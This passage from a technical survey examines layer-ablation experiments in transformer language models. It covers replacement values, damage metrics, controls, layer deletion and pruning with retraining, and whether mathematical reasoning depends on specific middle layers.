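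Training fits each layer to the states that the layers before it produce. After an ablation, later layers may receive states unlike any in training, and they can then fail even if the deleted part computed nothing about the answer.

Much of a layer's contribution seems to be upkeep of this kind. In his twelve-layer model, Oskin found that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the state it receives, regardless of what the model is about to predict. Skipping the layer removes this fixed part along with the rest.

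In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into thousands of small components. Given "< u , v", the model assigns the correct continuation, ">", a probability of 0.547. The researchers identified three components of the last layer's attention output that were involved at the position of "v". Ablating two of them lowered the probability only to 0.498. Ablating the remaining one, which they call a "bias" component, essentially destroyed the prediction.

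Bushnaq and colleagues think this component matters because it sets the typical size of the activations, which many later components depend on heavily. They doubt that it does anything sophisticated. If they had ablated all three components at once, the last layer's attention would have looked essential for closing the bracket. This is one prompt in a very small model, and the explanation is likely but untested. The third layer's attention output has a similar component, but even with it intact, the probability of ">" fell below 0.001 in a harsher test that also disturbed parts of the model thought to be unimportant.

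*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) shows how much a change can raise a model's loss merely because the model wasn't trained with it. Kim built small models with two stacks of layers, one that stores context and one that predicts the next token. Each predicting layer read from the storing layer at the same depth. When Kim made every predicting layer of a trained model read from the last storing layer instead, the loss rose by 0.68 nats per token. Yet models trained from scratch with that second arrangement had a loss 0.037 nats lower than the originals, so the damage came from imposing the arrangement after training. Likewise, ablating a layer measures how much the trained model depends on it, and a model trained without that layer might have performed well.

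Mean ablation usually disrupts a model less than zero ablation, but how much the choice matters depends on the model. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), researchers ablated small sets of units and measured the loss of accuracy on grammatical contrasts. In five models, the losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999, because average activations in those models are close to zero. In GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

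Realistic replacement values can also produce an unrealistic state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a disc of radius r that contains all the natural states. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre, even though each coordinate is realistic on its own. Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates pathways that the model does not normally use.

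A patch can produce the expected answer through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on the ordinary test prompts but could activate when a patch pushed the model into unusual states. A patch's distance from natural states did not reliably show whether it was misleading. On a task about "he" and "she", patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than other successful patches.

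Liu and Chen found signs of a similar problem in at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one demanding method on subject–verb agreement, in which the researchers excluded the genuine direction and an optimiser then searched for another one to patch. Simply copying a layer's output involves no such search, so it is probably less prone to this error.

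### Which measure of damage?

The same ablation can look severe or trivial depending on the score. Take two questions with two candidate answers each, and suppose that an ablation changes their probabilities as follows:

| | Right answer | Rival | KL divergence (nats) | Right answer's logit lead | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.90 → 0.55 | 0.10 → 0.45 | 0.293 | 2.20 → 0.20 | unchanged |
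| Question 2 | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.49 → 0.52 | 0.002 | 0.04 → −0.08 | flipped |

The KL divergence between the ablated and original outputs is more than 160 times larger for question 1 than for question 2. But the model now gives the wrong answer only on question 2, so the ablated layer counts as essential only for that question. Even a small disturbance of any kind could reverse a lead of 0.04, so many layers may appear essential on such near ties. Liu and Chen avoided this by keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly with a logit difference above 1.

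KL divergence needs no answer key and covers the whole vocabulary, so it also includes changes that are irrelevant to the question. Top-token agreement is the share of predictions whose top token stays the same after ablation. It counts a change from "a" to "the" the same as a change from "Lima" to "Cusco", and it counts a corrected mistake as a disagreement. Accuracy measures only whether answers are right or wrong, and it can depend on whether the model has to generate an answer or only rank given options.

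Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference when searching for components that matter, because it registers partial effects and is roughly a sum of the components' contributions. However, it compares only the chosen tokens, so "Lima" could stay ahead of "Cusco" while a comma overtakes both. General damage can also look like a specific effect. In a sufficiency test, the model initially assigns the wrong answer a high probability, so any patch that flattens its predictions will narrow the gap between the wrong answer and the right one.

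Because of the softmax, the same change in logits shifts probability more when the top answers are nearly tied than when one is far ahead, so the choice of measure affects which parts of a model appear to matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports patching experiments on the MLPs of GPT-2 XL as it recalled facts. The last token of the subject appeared much more important when the researchers measured probability than when they measured logit difference.

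### Controls

The replacement value affects the result, so a sound test repeats the ablation with several values. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested GPT-2 Small's recall of facts using zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps between inputs. The first layer's MLP ranked as the most important part of the model under all three, although the size of the contrasts varied. Rankings are not always so stable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified backup heads with a score of 0.60 using zeros and 0.75 using means, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

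An ablation test also needs a comparison with a random set of components of the same size. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers selected five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros lowered the score by 40.6%, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3%, compared with about 6% for five random heads. Scores on general tasks fell by only about 1%, so the damage was specific to mathematics. The grammar study's result is weaker, since mean ablation lowered accuracy by 7.88% for the selected units and 5.82% for random ones.

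A control set that matches the selected set only in number of components may not be enough. The random sets in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* contained as many heads as the selected sets, but their heads were spread differently across layers. In some of Kim's models, the selected heads stood out from the controls only after Kim excluded first-layer heads from the control group, a step added after the initial analysis. The natural comparison for a whole layer is every other layer of the same model, and for a block, every other block of the same length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends similar checks for patching, including testing new families of prompts and patching in unrelated states.

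Researchers should also look at what the model produces in place of the right answer. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer spread the model's probability widely over the vocabulary, a sign of general breakdown. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the third layer's attention output at "v" in their bracket prompt, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.02, but that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model could still predict that a bracket was due, but not which one. Ablating the second layer's attention output at "v" lowered ">" to 0.015, and the top token became the end-of-text marker, at only 0.056. Both results would count as the same error in a measure of accuracy, but only the third layer's result points clearly to a role in choosing the bracket.

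## Which layers can be deleted without changing the answer?

Skipping any one of the middle layers of a language model usually leaves most of its next-token predictions unchanged, while skipping the first layer ruins them. Researchers have found this pattern in many open-weight models by deleting one layer at a time. When they delete long blocks of layers, the results depend heavily on the task and on whether they retrain the model afterwards.

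### One layer at a time

Besides swapping neighbouring layers, Lad and colleagues deleted each layer of their GPT-2 and Pythia models, one at a time. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions on ordinary text. That range must leave out the first layer, because deleting it was catastrophic in every model. Deleting one of the last layers also did more harm than deleting one in the middle. In the 2025 version of the study, the test covers sixteen models from five families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores on three benchmarks followed much the same pattern.

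*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which introduced the tuned lens, had already reported a similar experiment. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token (lower is better).

Lad and colleagues think the first layer is an extension of the embedding. The second layer never receives the bare embedding in training, so deleting the first layer gives the rest of the model unfamiliar input. Attention in the first layer can already read earlier tokens, so their description of the layer as a function of the current token alone is not quite right. That description fits the first MLP in the Pythia models, whose only input is the embedding.

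If this account is correct, the first layer is essential for nearly every answer, but for a reason that has little to do with any particular answer. The first layer also stood out in a different kind of test. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) copied the weights of one layer of GPT-2 Medium over those of another and measured how much the output changed. The average KL divergence was 2.6 nats for the first and second layers. For each of the other 22 pairs of neighbouring layers, it was below 0.1 nats, even in the worse of the two directions.

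### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that the damage from deleting a layer varies with depth because models work in four stages. In the first, detokenization, early layers join tokens into words and names. These layers attend mostly to the few tokens just before the current one, while later layers attend more widely. In one Pythia model, the researchers found an early attention head that carries information from the first tokens of a word such as "shenanigans" to its last token. The head doesn't do this when the tokens don't form a word.

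During the second stage, feature engineering, the model computes what the words mean in context but does little to narrow down the next token. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the state at one layer, to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked around the middle layers at only a little over 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the same depth, the logit lens still spread its probability over many tokens.

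Prediction ensembling begins around the model's midpoint, where the decoded predictions narrow and start to approach the final one. More of the MLP units in these layers are "prediction neurons", whose output weights strongly raise the scores of particular tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers used such neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". A probe on a group of them did better than a probe on any single one, as one would expect if the model combines many weak signals.

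In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLPs make their largest additions to the stream. Lad and colleagues called this stage residual sharpening. To test this, they ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the later half of the model concentrated its final predictions more than repeating earlier blocks did. In the published abstract of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, they renamed the stage residual calibration and presented the four stages as a hypothesis, whereas the earlier abstract had presented them as a framework.

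The deletion results support only part of the proposed division into stages. They distinguish the first layer and the last few from the robust layers in between. The second and third stages both lie in that robust middle, so the evidence for the boundary between them comes from probes, lenses and an analysis of the weights. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average.

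### Skipping, shuffling and repeating the middle

One reason the middle layers might be easy to delete is that they all do the same thing. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tested this on Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. Without retraining the model, they left the first and last layers alone and changed how the layers between them ran. They scored each version on five benchmarks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The table lists the changes from most to least harmful by median score.

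| Change | What runs in the middle |
|---|---|
| Repeat | The centre layer, once in place of each middle layer |
| Skip | Nothing |
| Parallel | Every middle layer on the same input, with their outputs averaged |
| Reverse | Every middle layer, last one first |
| Random order | Every middle layer, in a shuffled order |
| Looped parallel | The parallel version three times, each time on its own averaged output |

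Repeating one of the middle layers was worse than running none of them, but it would have been harmless if they were copies of one another. The middle layers therefore do different work, though the model can often manage without some of it. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the centre layer made the states drift away from those that later layers normally receive, while skipping layers preserved the usual pattern of similarity between states.

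Looping helped the parallel version, and the best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers run in parallel. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have written something for them to respond to. There may also be a simpler reason. When M layers receive the same state h, layer i outputs h + c_i, and the average of the outputs is

h + (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_M) / M

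Averaging divides each layer's contribution by M, so the M layers together add about as much as a single layer. Each further loop restores some of the lost contribution.

The damage also varied by task. Scores fell fastest on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fell more slowly on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. In the parallel version, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. The next section covers whether problems that need several steps rely on particular layers.

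When Sun and colleagues skipped the same share of layers in Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, performance fell by about the same amount in all three. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. A finding that the order of the middle layers hardly matters in one model may therefore not hold for another of similar size.

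### Choosing a block to remove

Testing every combination of layers to prune would take too long. *ShortGPT*, a widely used pruning method, ranks layers by how much they change the direction of the residual stream. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for this score, called Block Influence:

BI = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output

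A layer that leaves the direction of the residual stream unchanged scores 0. *ShortGPT* (2024) reports that deleting the lowest-scoring layers can remove about 25% of a model's parameters while keeping up to about 90% of its performance.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, applied a similar idea to whole blocks. To remove n layers, they compared the state entering layer l with the state entering layer l + n, at the last token of a text:

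d = (1/π) · arccos(cosine similarity of the two states)

The distance d is 0 if the states point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers averaged d over many texts, deleted the block with the smallest average, and connected the layers on either side of it. They reasoned that if a block barely changes the stream's direction, the layer after it will receive nearly the same input once the block is gone. In most of the seven models they tested, the block with the smallest average was deep in the stack but did not include the final layer, which changed the stream a great deal.

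Removing a block that barely turns the stream can still change the answer. The distance measures movement in every direction, but Lima's lead over Cusco depends only on movement along w, the direction that separates their scores. If the question is close, the block could move the stream just far enough along w to decide it. Garcia found that similarity can also be a poor guide on average. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layer chosen by a common measure of similarity between internal states raised perplexity by 9.6%. Garcia then swapped pairs of layers and chose a layer from the pair whose swap changed the output least. Removing that layer raised perplexity by only 2.5%.

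Gromov and colleagues deleted larger and larger blocks of layers, retrained each model briefly, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy stayed nearly level and then dropped abruptly to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Among these models, the often-repeated result that half the layers can be deleted therefore applies only to Llama-2, and only to this kind of multiple-choice test.

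Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B got worse on GSM8K and HellaSwag as soon as they removed any layers. Long answers were probably not the cause, because accuracy on MMLU stayed level at first even when the model had to write out its reasoning, although it started at only about 43%. They conclude that the deeper layers may matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. But they count HellaSwag as a reasoning task, while Sun and colleagues use it as an example of a task that needs little more than a grasp of meaning. The two studies also deleted different layers from different models, and classifying tasks as "reasoning" does not explain why their results differ.

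### What retraining changes

Gromov and colleagues call their brief retraining "healing". They trained a small number of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Healing improved MMLU scores only modestly and moved the point of collapse only slightly. It affected next-token loss much more. Without healing, the loss rose to the level of random guessing at about the same point as MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily, even after the researchers had removed 80% of the layers in Llama-2-70B. A healed model could thus predict web text reasonably well while guessing on MMLU.

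Deleting a layer tests whether the model used it to produce the answer. Retraining the model afterwards makes it more useful, but the experiment then tests whether a model can learn to do without the layer. On prompt B in the four-layer model, deleting layer 2 leaves the right answer 0.5 behind. If retraining then raises layer 1's addition from 2 to 3, the right answer leads by 0.5 again. An engineer could then safely leave layer 2 out, even though the original model needed it to get this answer right.

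Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last one, instead of choosing the block by distance. Before healing, Llama-2-70B's accuracy on question answering quickly fell towards chance, and its loss rose sharply. After healing, the model did about as well as one that had lost the block chosen by distance. The original model's answers therefore depended heavily on which layers were deleted, but testing only the healed models would not have shown this.

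Gromov and colleagues think healing, the short training after layers are deleted, mainly repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut and does not teach the model anything new. This is plausible because the training is short. But the remaining layers may also have taken over some of the deleted layers' work, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the recovery came from each.

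How much performance a pruned model recovers also depends on the task. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, deleted a quarter of the layers of several models and retrained them on responses written by the original models. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63% on tasks where it had to generate a solution.

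The researchers then made recovery easier by retraining all the pruned models' weights on GSM8K's own training problems. Llama's score on the test problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the full model. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. More training might close the gaps, and Shrestha and colleagues do not rule out full recovery. However, they found that a publicly released model with half its layers removed kept only about half of its original performance on GSM8K, even after retraining on about 94 billion tokens and further fine-tuning.

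Sun and colleagues retrained shortened versions of Llama2-7B for one pass through ARC's training questions. Retraining raised scores when they had skipped fewer than about 30% of the layers, but lowered them when they had skipped more.

### What an average can hide

Reports that most layers are dispensable can obscure a few that are not. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, profiled all 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a very small model. The profile is not a record of deletions. It shows what happened to perplexity when Wietrzykowski replaced a layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights:

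W_l → (W_{l−1} + W_{l+1}) / 2

| Layer (counting from 0) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 11 | 63,419% |
| 10 | 9,871% |
| 1 and 8 | 2,737% and 2,396% |
| 2, 9, 24, 27 and 28 | 115% to 378% |
| 23 | 67% |
| The 18 others with two neighbours | −0.6% to 28% |

Over these 28 layers, the median rise in perplexity is 23% and the mean is about 2,850%. Layer 11 alone accounts for four fifths of the mean, and its effect could not be predicted from either figure. Perplexity exaggerates the difference between layer 11 and the others because it is an exponential of the loss. The loss itself rises by about 6.5 nats per token for layer 11 and 0.2 for a typical layer, which is still a large difference.

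The profile does not show that layer 11 would be the worst one to delete. Garcia found that averaging the weights of two layers can change a model's output enormously even when swapping the layers does little harm, so part of the damage may come from the unsuitable replacement. Adding random noise to layer 11's weights raised perplexity from 22.6 to 4,323, which is some independent evidence that the layer matters. Wietrzykowski calls layers 14 and 17 "anti-layers" because noise in them lowered perplexity, but the test used only ten sentences, so this could easily be due to chance.

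The published profile lists the first and last layers at 0.0% and classes them as redundant. Neither has two neighbours to average, so the zeros probably mean that Wietrzykowski did not test them. Adding noise to the last layer raised perplexity to 1,289, which suggests that the layer is not redundant. Wietrzykowski also set the weights of nine "redundant" layers to zero at once, and perplexity rose above 15 million. The profile labels exactly nine layers redundant, including the first and last, so this result is probably weak evidence of how well the model could do without the other seven.

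Studies that measure agreement on ordinary text also average over tokens, many of which are easy to predict, such as the "of" in "as a matter of fact". Suppose that 80% of the predictions in a passage are so easy that deleting a layer never changes them. If the altered model agrees with the original on 90% of all tokens, it has changed half of the remaining predictions. The answer to a factual question is more likely to be among these harder tokens. The 72% to 95% that Lad and colleagues report also counts agreement with the original model whether or not its prediction was correct, so it is not the share of correct answers that survive.

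Results for single tasks can differ greatly from results on general text. Shrestha and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, without retraining. For most layers, the deletion hardly changed how well the models summarized news articles. On mathematics and programming problems, some deletions also did little harm, but others caused steep drops in performance. The positions of the layers that caused these drops differed between models and tasks.

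## Do answers that need several steps depend on particular layers?

Deleting a single middle layer can sharply reduce a model's accuracy on mathematics problems while harming its recall of facts much less. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, found this by skipping each layer in turn in four versions of Qwen2.5-7B and four of Llama-3.1-8B. The four versions in each family were a base model (pretrained only), an instruction-tuned model, a distilled model (trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model) and a model trained by reinforcement learning.

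The models answered 1,000 problems from GSM8K, the 500 problems in MATH500, which are harder, and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which they had to answer from memory. Mathematics accuracy fell most without layer 23 in the Qwen models and without layers 15 and 18 in most of the Llama models (counting layers from 0). These deletions removed 60% to 80% of the original accuracy. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were only 10% to 30%. Those figures presumably leave out the earliest layers, because the Qwen models could not write coherent text without layer 1, and the Llama models could not do so without their first two layers.

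The same layers mattered in all four versions of each model and at every difficulty level in MATH500. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes these layers' importance and that later training preserves it. Their evidence that later training preserves it is good, at least in these two model families. But they tested only finished base models, so they can't say when in pretraining the layers became important.

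Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, used another method to test the effect of later training. In a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the attention output matrix of one layer at a time with the matrix from the original model. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by at most 6 percentage points, so the two models' matrices are nearly interchangeable at any single layer. They emphasise that distillation made the model somewhat more robust, but it still lost about 60 points when they deleted certain early or middle layers.

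Nepal and colleagues also deleted the attention and MLP parts of each layer separately in the instruction-tuned models. Both parts contributed to the drop at Qwen's layer 23 and at Llama's layer 15. At Llama's layer 18, deleting the MLP did nearly as much damage as deleting the whole layer, while deleting the attention part did little.

### A clue from clustering

To investigate why these layers matter, Nepal and colleagues measured how the model regroups tokens as it processes a text. They sorted the token states at each layer into 50 clusters and compared each layer's clusters with those at layer 0, using normalised mutual information:

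NMI = 2 · I(C_0, C_l) / (H(C_0) + H(C_l))

C_0 and C_l are the two sets of clusters, and H is the entropy of a set. The mutual information I measures how much knowing a token's cluster at one layer reduces uncertainty about its cluster at the other. NMI is 1 if the clusters are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

NMI dropped sharply on mathematics text between layers 20 and 25 in the Qwen models and between layers 13 and 18 in the Llama models, but stayed nearly level on TriviaQA. Earlier research suggests that the first layers group tokens of the same kind, such as numbers with numbers. Nepal and colleagues conjecture that the critical layers mix these groups because solving a problem requires relating numbers to operators and words.

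This exploratory analysis used one long prompt of 14 mathematics problems with solutions and another of 20 trivia questions with answers. The results may depend on that format, and mixing unrelated problems may have affected the clusters. The models also read finished solutions in a single pass instead of writing their own.

Nepal and colleagues point out that trivia questions contain fewer kinds of tokens, and this alone could keep the clusters stable. The overlap with the critical layers is also weak evidence, because the drop in the Qwen models covers six of 28 layers and a layer chosen at random would fall inside it about one time in five.

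### Choosing an option and writing an answer

The scoring method can change which layers look important. Song and colleagues deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored both models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU in more than one way. In likelihood scoring, the researchers count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model writes nothing. In generation scoring, the model writes freely until it reaches an answer.

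Only the first few layers appeared important with likelihood scoring, but when the same questions were scored by generation, deleting middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops in performance. Song and colleagues conclude that likelihood scoring underestimates how fragile a model is, and that reasoning and coherence over long texts depend on the deeper layers.

The two scores can differ. Suppose the right option is B, and the full model gives the token "B" a probability of 90%. After a deletion, it gives "B" 5%, each of the other three letters 2%, and the remaining 89% to words that begin an irrelevant sentence. Likelihood scoring still counts the answer as correct, because "B" is more likely than "A", "C" or "D", but in free generation the model will probably write an irrelevant sentence.

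In this example, the model can no longer state the answer in the expected form, but it still gives the right option a higher probability than the others. Generation scoring doesn't distinguish this from a failure to work out the answer, so the MMLU result doesn't establish that the deeper layers perform reasoning.

Deleting layers doesn't always cause a steep drop in accuracy on mathematics problems. Song and colleagues used likelihood scoring to test Llama-3.1-8B on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, and the worst deletion lowered accuracy by about 6 points. On GSM8K, where the same model had to write out solutions, the worst deletions lowered accuracy by about 60 points. The comparison is loose because the problems differ and the model may have had less accuracy to lose on MathQA, but it suggests that having to write a solution accounts for some of the larger drop on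 GSM8K.

Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K dropped sharply when Song and colleagues deleted layer 6, 23 or 35. Some deletions lowered the score by more than 50 points, and the pattern was similar whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. Layer 23 was also the critical layer in Nepal and colleagues' Qwen models, but this is probably a coincidence, because Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36, which puts layer 23 at a different relative depth in each.

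In layer 35, deleting any one of certain attention heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while deleting most of the others had little or no effect. The heads whose deletion lowered accuracy, which Song and colleagues call reasoning heads, tended to fall in the same groups. In this model, heads in the same group share some of their attention computations.

That name is doubtful, because layer 35 is the last layer. No later layer can use its output, so these heads can influence the rest of the solution only by changing which token the model writes. They might look up a number the solution needs, but they might also keep the output in a usable format or regulate the size of the activations. Reading what the model writes with these heads removed would help distinguish these possibilities.

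### How small errors add up

A solution to a school mathematics problem can run to 200 tokens, whereas the answer to a trivia question may take only five. Suppose that deleting a layer gives every token the same small chance of going wrong, and that any wrong token spoils the answer. If each token survives with probability p, and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens survives with probability pⁿ:

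| Survival of each token | Answer of 5 tokens | Solution of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 82% |
| 0.995 | 97.5% | 37% |

With p = 0.995, the same deletion would eliminate 2.5% of the correct trivia answers and 63% of the correct mathematics answers. A large gap between the two tasks can therefore arise even if the layer has no special role in reasoning.

The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of length. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens are easy to predict from their surroundings and that errors concentrate in a few key ones. They replace pⁿ with a formula that has two error rates:

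P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower error rate for the other tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. Their model combines other people's results, and they have not fitted it to a benchmark. It is still more realistic for mathematics, where a language model can often rephrase a sentence without harm but can't change 300 to 2,400.

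Compounding also can't explain why one layer matters so much more than its neighbours. Suppose that 30% of correct solutions survive without layer 23 and 95% survive without layer 22. Under the simple formula, the damage per token is −ln(survival)/n, so the ratio between the two layers is

ln(0.30) / ln(0.95) ≈ 23

Ablating layer 23 must do about 23 times as much damage per token as ablating layer 22, whether solutions have 20 tokens or 2,000, because the length n cancels out. Length makes the difference visible, but something about layer 23 must cause it.

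Short answers could also hide such a difference. In this example, a five-token answer would stay correct 97% of the time without layer 23 and 99.9% of the time without layer 22, a gap that would be hard to see in a test of 1,000 questions. The lack of a sharp peak on TriviaQA is therefore weaker evidence against a critical layer for factual recall than it seems.

### Fluent text with wrong numbers

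Nepal and colleagues found that without layer 23, the Qwen models' answers got worse but their text remained largely fluent, which suggests that the deletion did not damage all tokens equally. One problem asks how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at a rate of 8 pages every 20 minutes. Without layer 23, the base Qwen model correctly worked out a rate of 0.4 pages per minute and set up the division 120/0.4, but it gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300. The base Llama model without layer 15 also used a sound method, but it computed 20/8 as 4 and later 480/60 as 96.

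Shrestha and colleagues checked fluency more systematically by measuring repetition in the text that models wrote after losing one layer. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, deleting layers near the steep drops in mathematics and programming accuracy left the text largely intact. In Mistral-7B, deleting layer 24 sharply increased repetition without a matching loss of accuracy, because the model gave a valid answer and then continued with repetitive text.

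These results are consistent with layer ablation mainly damaging a few tokens, such as the results of calculations. If a solution contains ten calculated numbers and each is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Errors still compound, but over ten numbers instead of 200 tokens, and the damage to each number is large.

Sampling may increase the damage from deleting a layer. Nepal and colleagues drew tokens at random, with settings that favoured probable tokens and excluded unlikely ones. Suppose a deletion lowers the probability of the right digit from 99% to 60% and raises that of a wrong digit from 1% to 40%. The right digit is still the most probable, but under those settings the model would write the wrong one about 36% of the time, whereas the full model would never write it. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from changes in confidence at individual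 tokens, and always choosing the most probable token would remove that source of error.

### Answers of one token

At least part of the damage occurs within the prediction of a single token, so compounding does not fully explain it. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with 200 problems such as "(7 + 5) − 6", whose answers are single digits. Deleting one layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered the share of problems on which the right digit ranked first. The layers that had this effect were mostly the same ones whose deletion hurt performance on GSM8K.

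In a second test, they removed seven layers from Qwen-2.5-7B and compared one-token answers with answers that the model wrote freely:

| | One-token answer | Freely written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 96% | 80% |
| Seven layers removed | 37% | 22% |
| After retraining | 74% | 59% |

Removing the seven layers lowered the score by 59 points with one-token answers and 58 points with free writing, even though free writing makes the task harder for every version of the model. Because this test removed all seven layers together, it doesn't directly explain the effect of layer 23 alone.

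Studies of arithmetic in Llama models suggest what layer 15 might do. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) used sums such as "A + B + C =" that Llama-3-8B can answer in one token. They replaced each token's state with its average over other sums that had the same token in that position. This keeps information about the token and the type of problem but removes information about the other numbers in the sum. Replacing the states across the first 15 layers (0 to 14) did little harm, but accuracy collapsed when the replacement also covered layer 15.

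Mamidanna and colleagues then restricted attention after layer 14 so that only the last token could read the numbers, and only in layers 15 and 16. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the full model solved, and the same restriction worked equally well in Llama-3.1-8B. The restriction worked less well for some other operations. With it, Llama-3.1-8B solved only about half of the multiplication problems it had solved before. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also found that the two numbers in an addition reach the last token at layers 15 and 16 of Llama 3 8B.

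Llama's layer 15 may therefore be critical because it brings together the numbers in a calculation. Layer 18, where the MLP matters most, may then help compute the result. This is a plausible guess, but the arithmetic studies used isolated sums rather than the calculations inside a GSM8K solution.

Deleting layers can harm more than arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues report that deleting layer 23 from Qwen-2.5-7B also sharply increased mismatched brackets in the code it wrote. When they removed seven layers and asked the model only to supply a missing final bracket, accuracy fell from 85% to 40%. Calculating a sum and closing a bracket both require one exact token that depends on particular earlier tokens. The removed layers may support that kind of precision, in which case "reasoning layers" is too narrow a name.

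Shrestha and colleagues had a language model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the full Qwen model and 100 from the version that was briefly retrained after seven layers were removed. Faulty logic alone accounted for 67 errors in the full model and 66 in the shortened one, which further complicates the arithmetic explanation. Errors caused by arithmetic alone rose from 14 to 23, and the researchers conclude that calculation causes a larger share of the failures after pruning.

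However, the shortened model makes far more mistakes overall. It gets about 71% of GSM8K problems wrong, compared with about 11% for the full model. If the samples are representative, errors of logic alone rose from about 7% of all problems to 47%, and errors of arithmetic alone rose from 1.5% to 16%. So, at least when seven layers are removed, most of the additional failures are failures of logic.

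### Matching the length

With one-token answers, errors can't compound, but the model also doesn't have to carry out a plan. In a second comparison, researchers could have models write about 200 tokens of explanation before answering trivia questions, then compare how deleting each layer affects those answers and mathematics solutions of the same length. If length explains the fragility, the layers that are critical for mathematics should also become critical for trivia. Otherwise, mathematics must depend on something more specific.

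Nepal and colleagues' experiment partly tests this. On TriviaQA, they told the base and reinforcement-trained Llama models to think step by step, and the distilled models in both families also wrote out their reasoning. No sharply critical layer appeared in these models either, which is evidence against length alone as the explanation. But the researchers didn't match the lengths of the responses, and they marked a trivia response as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. Under that rule, a mistake in the explanation often doesn't affect the score, whereas a wrong number early in a mathematics solution usually makes the final answer wrong.

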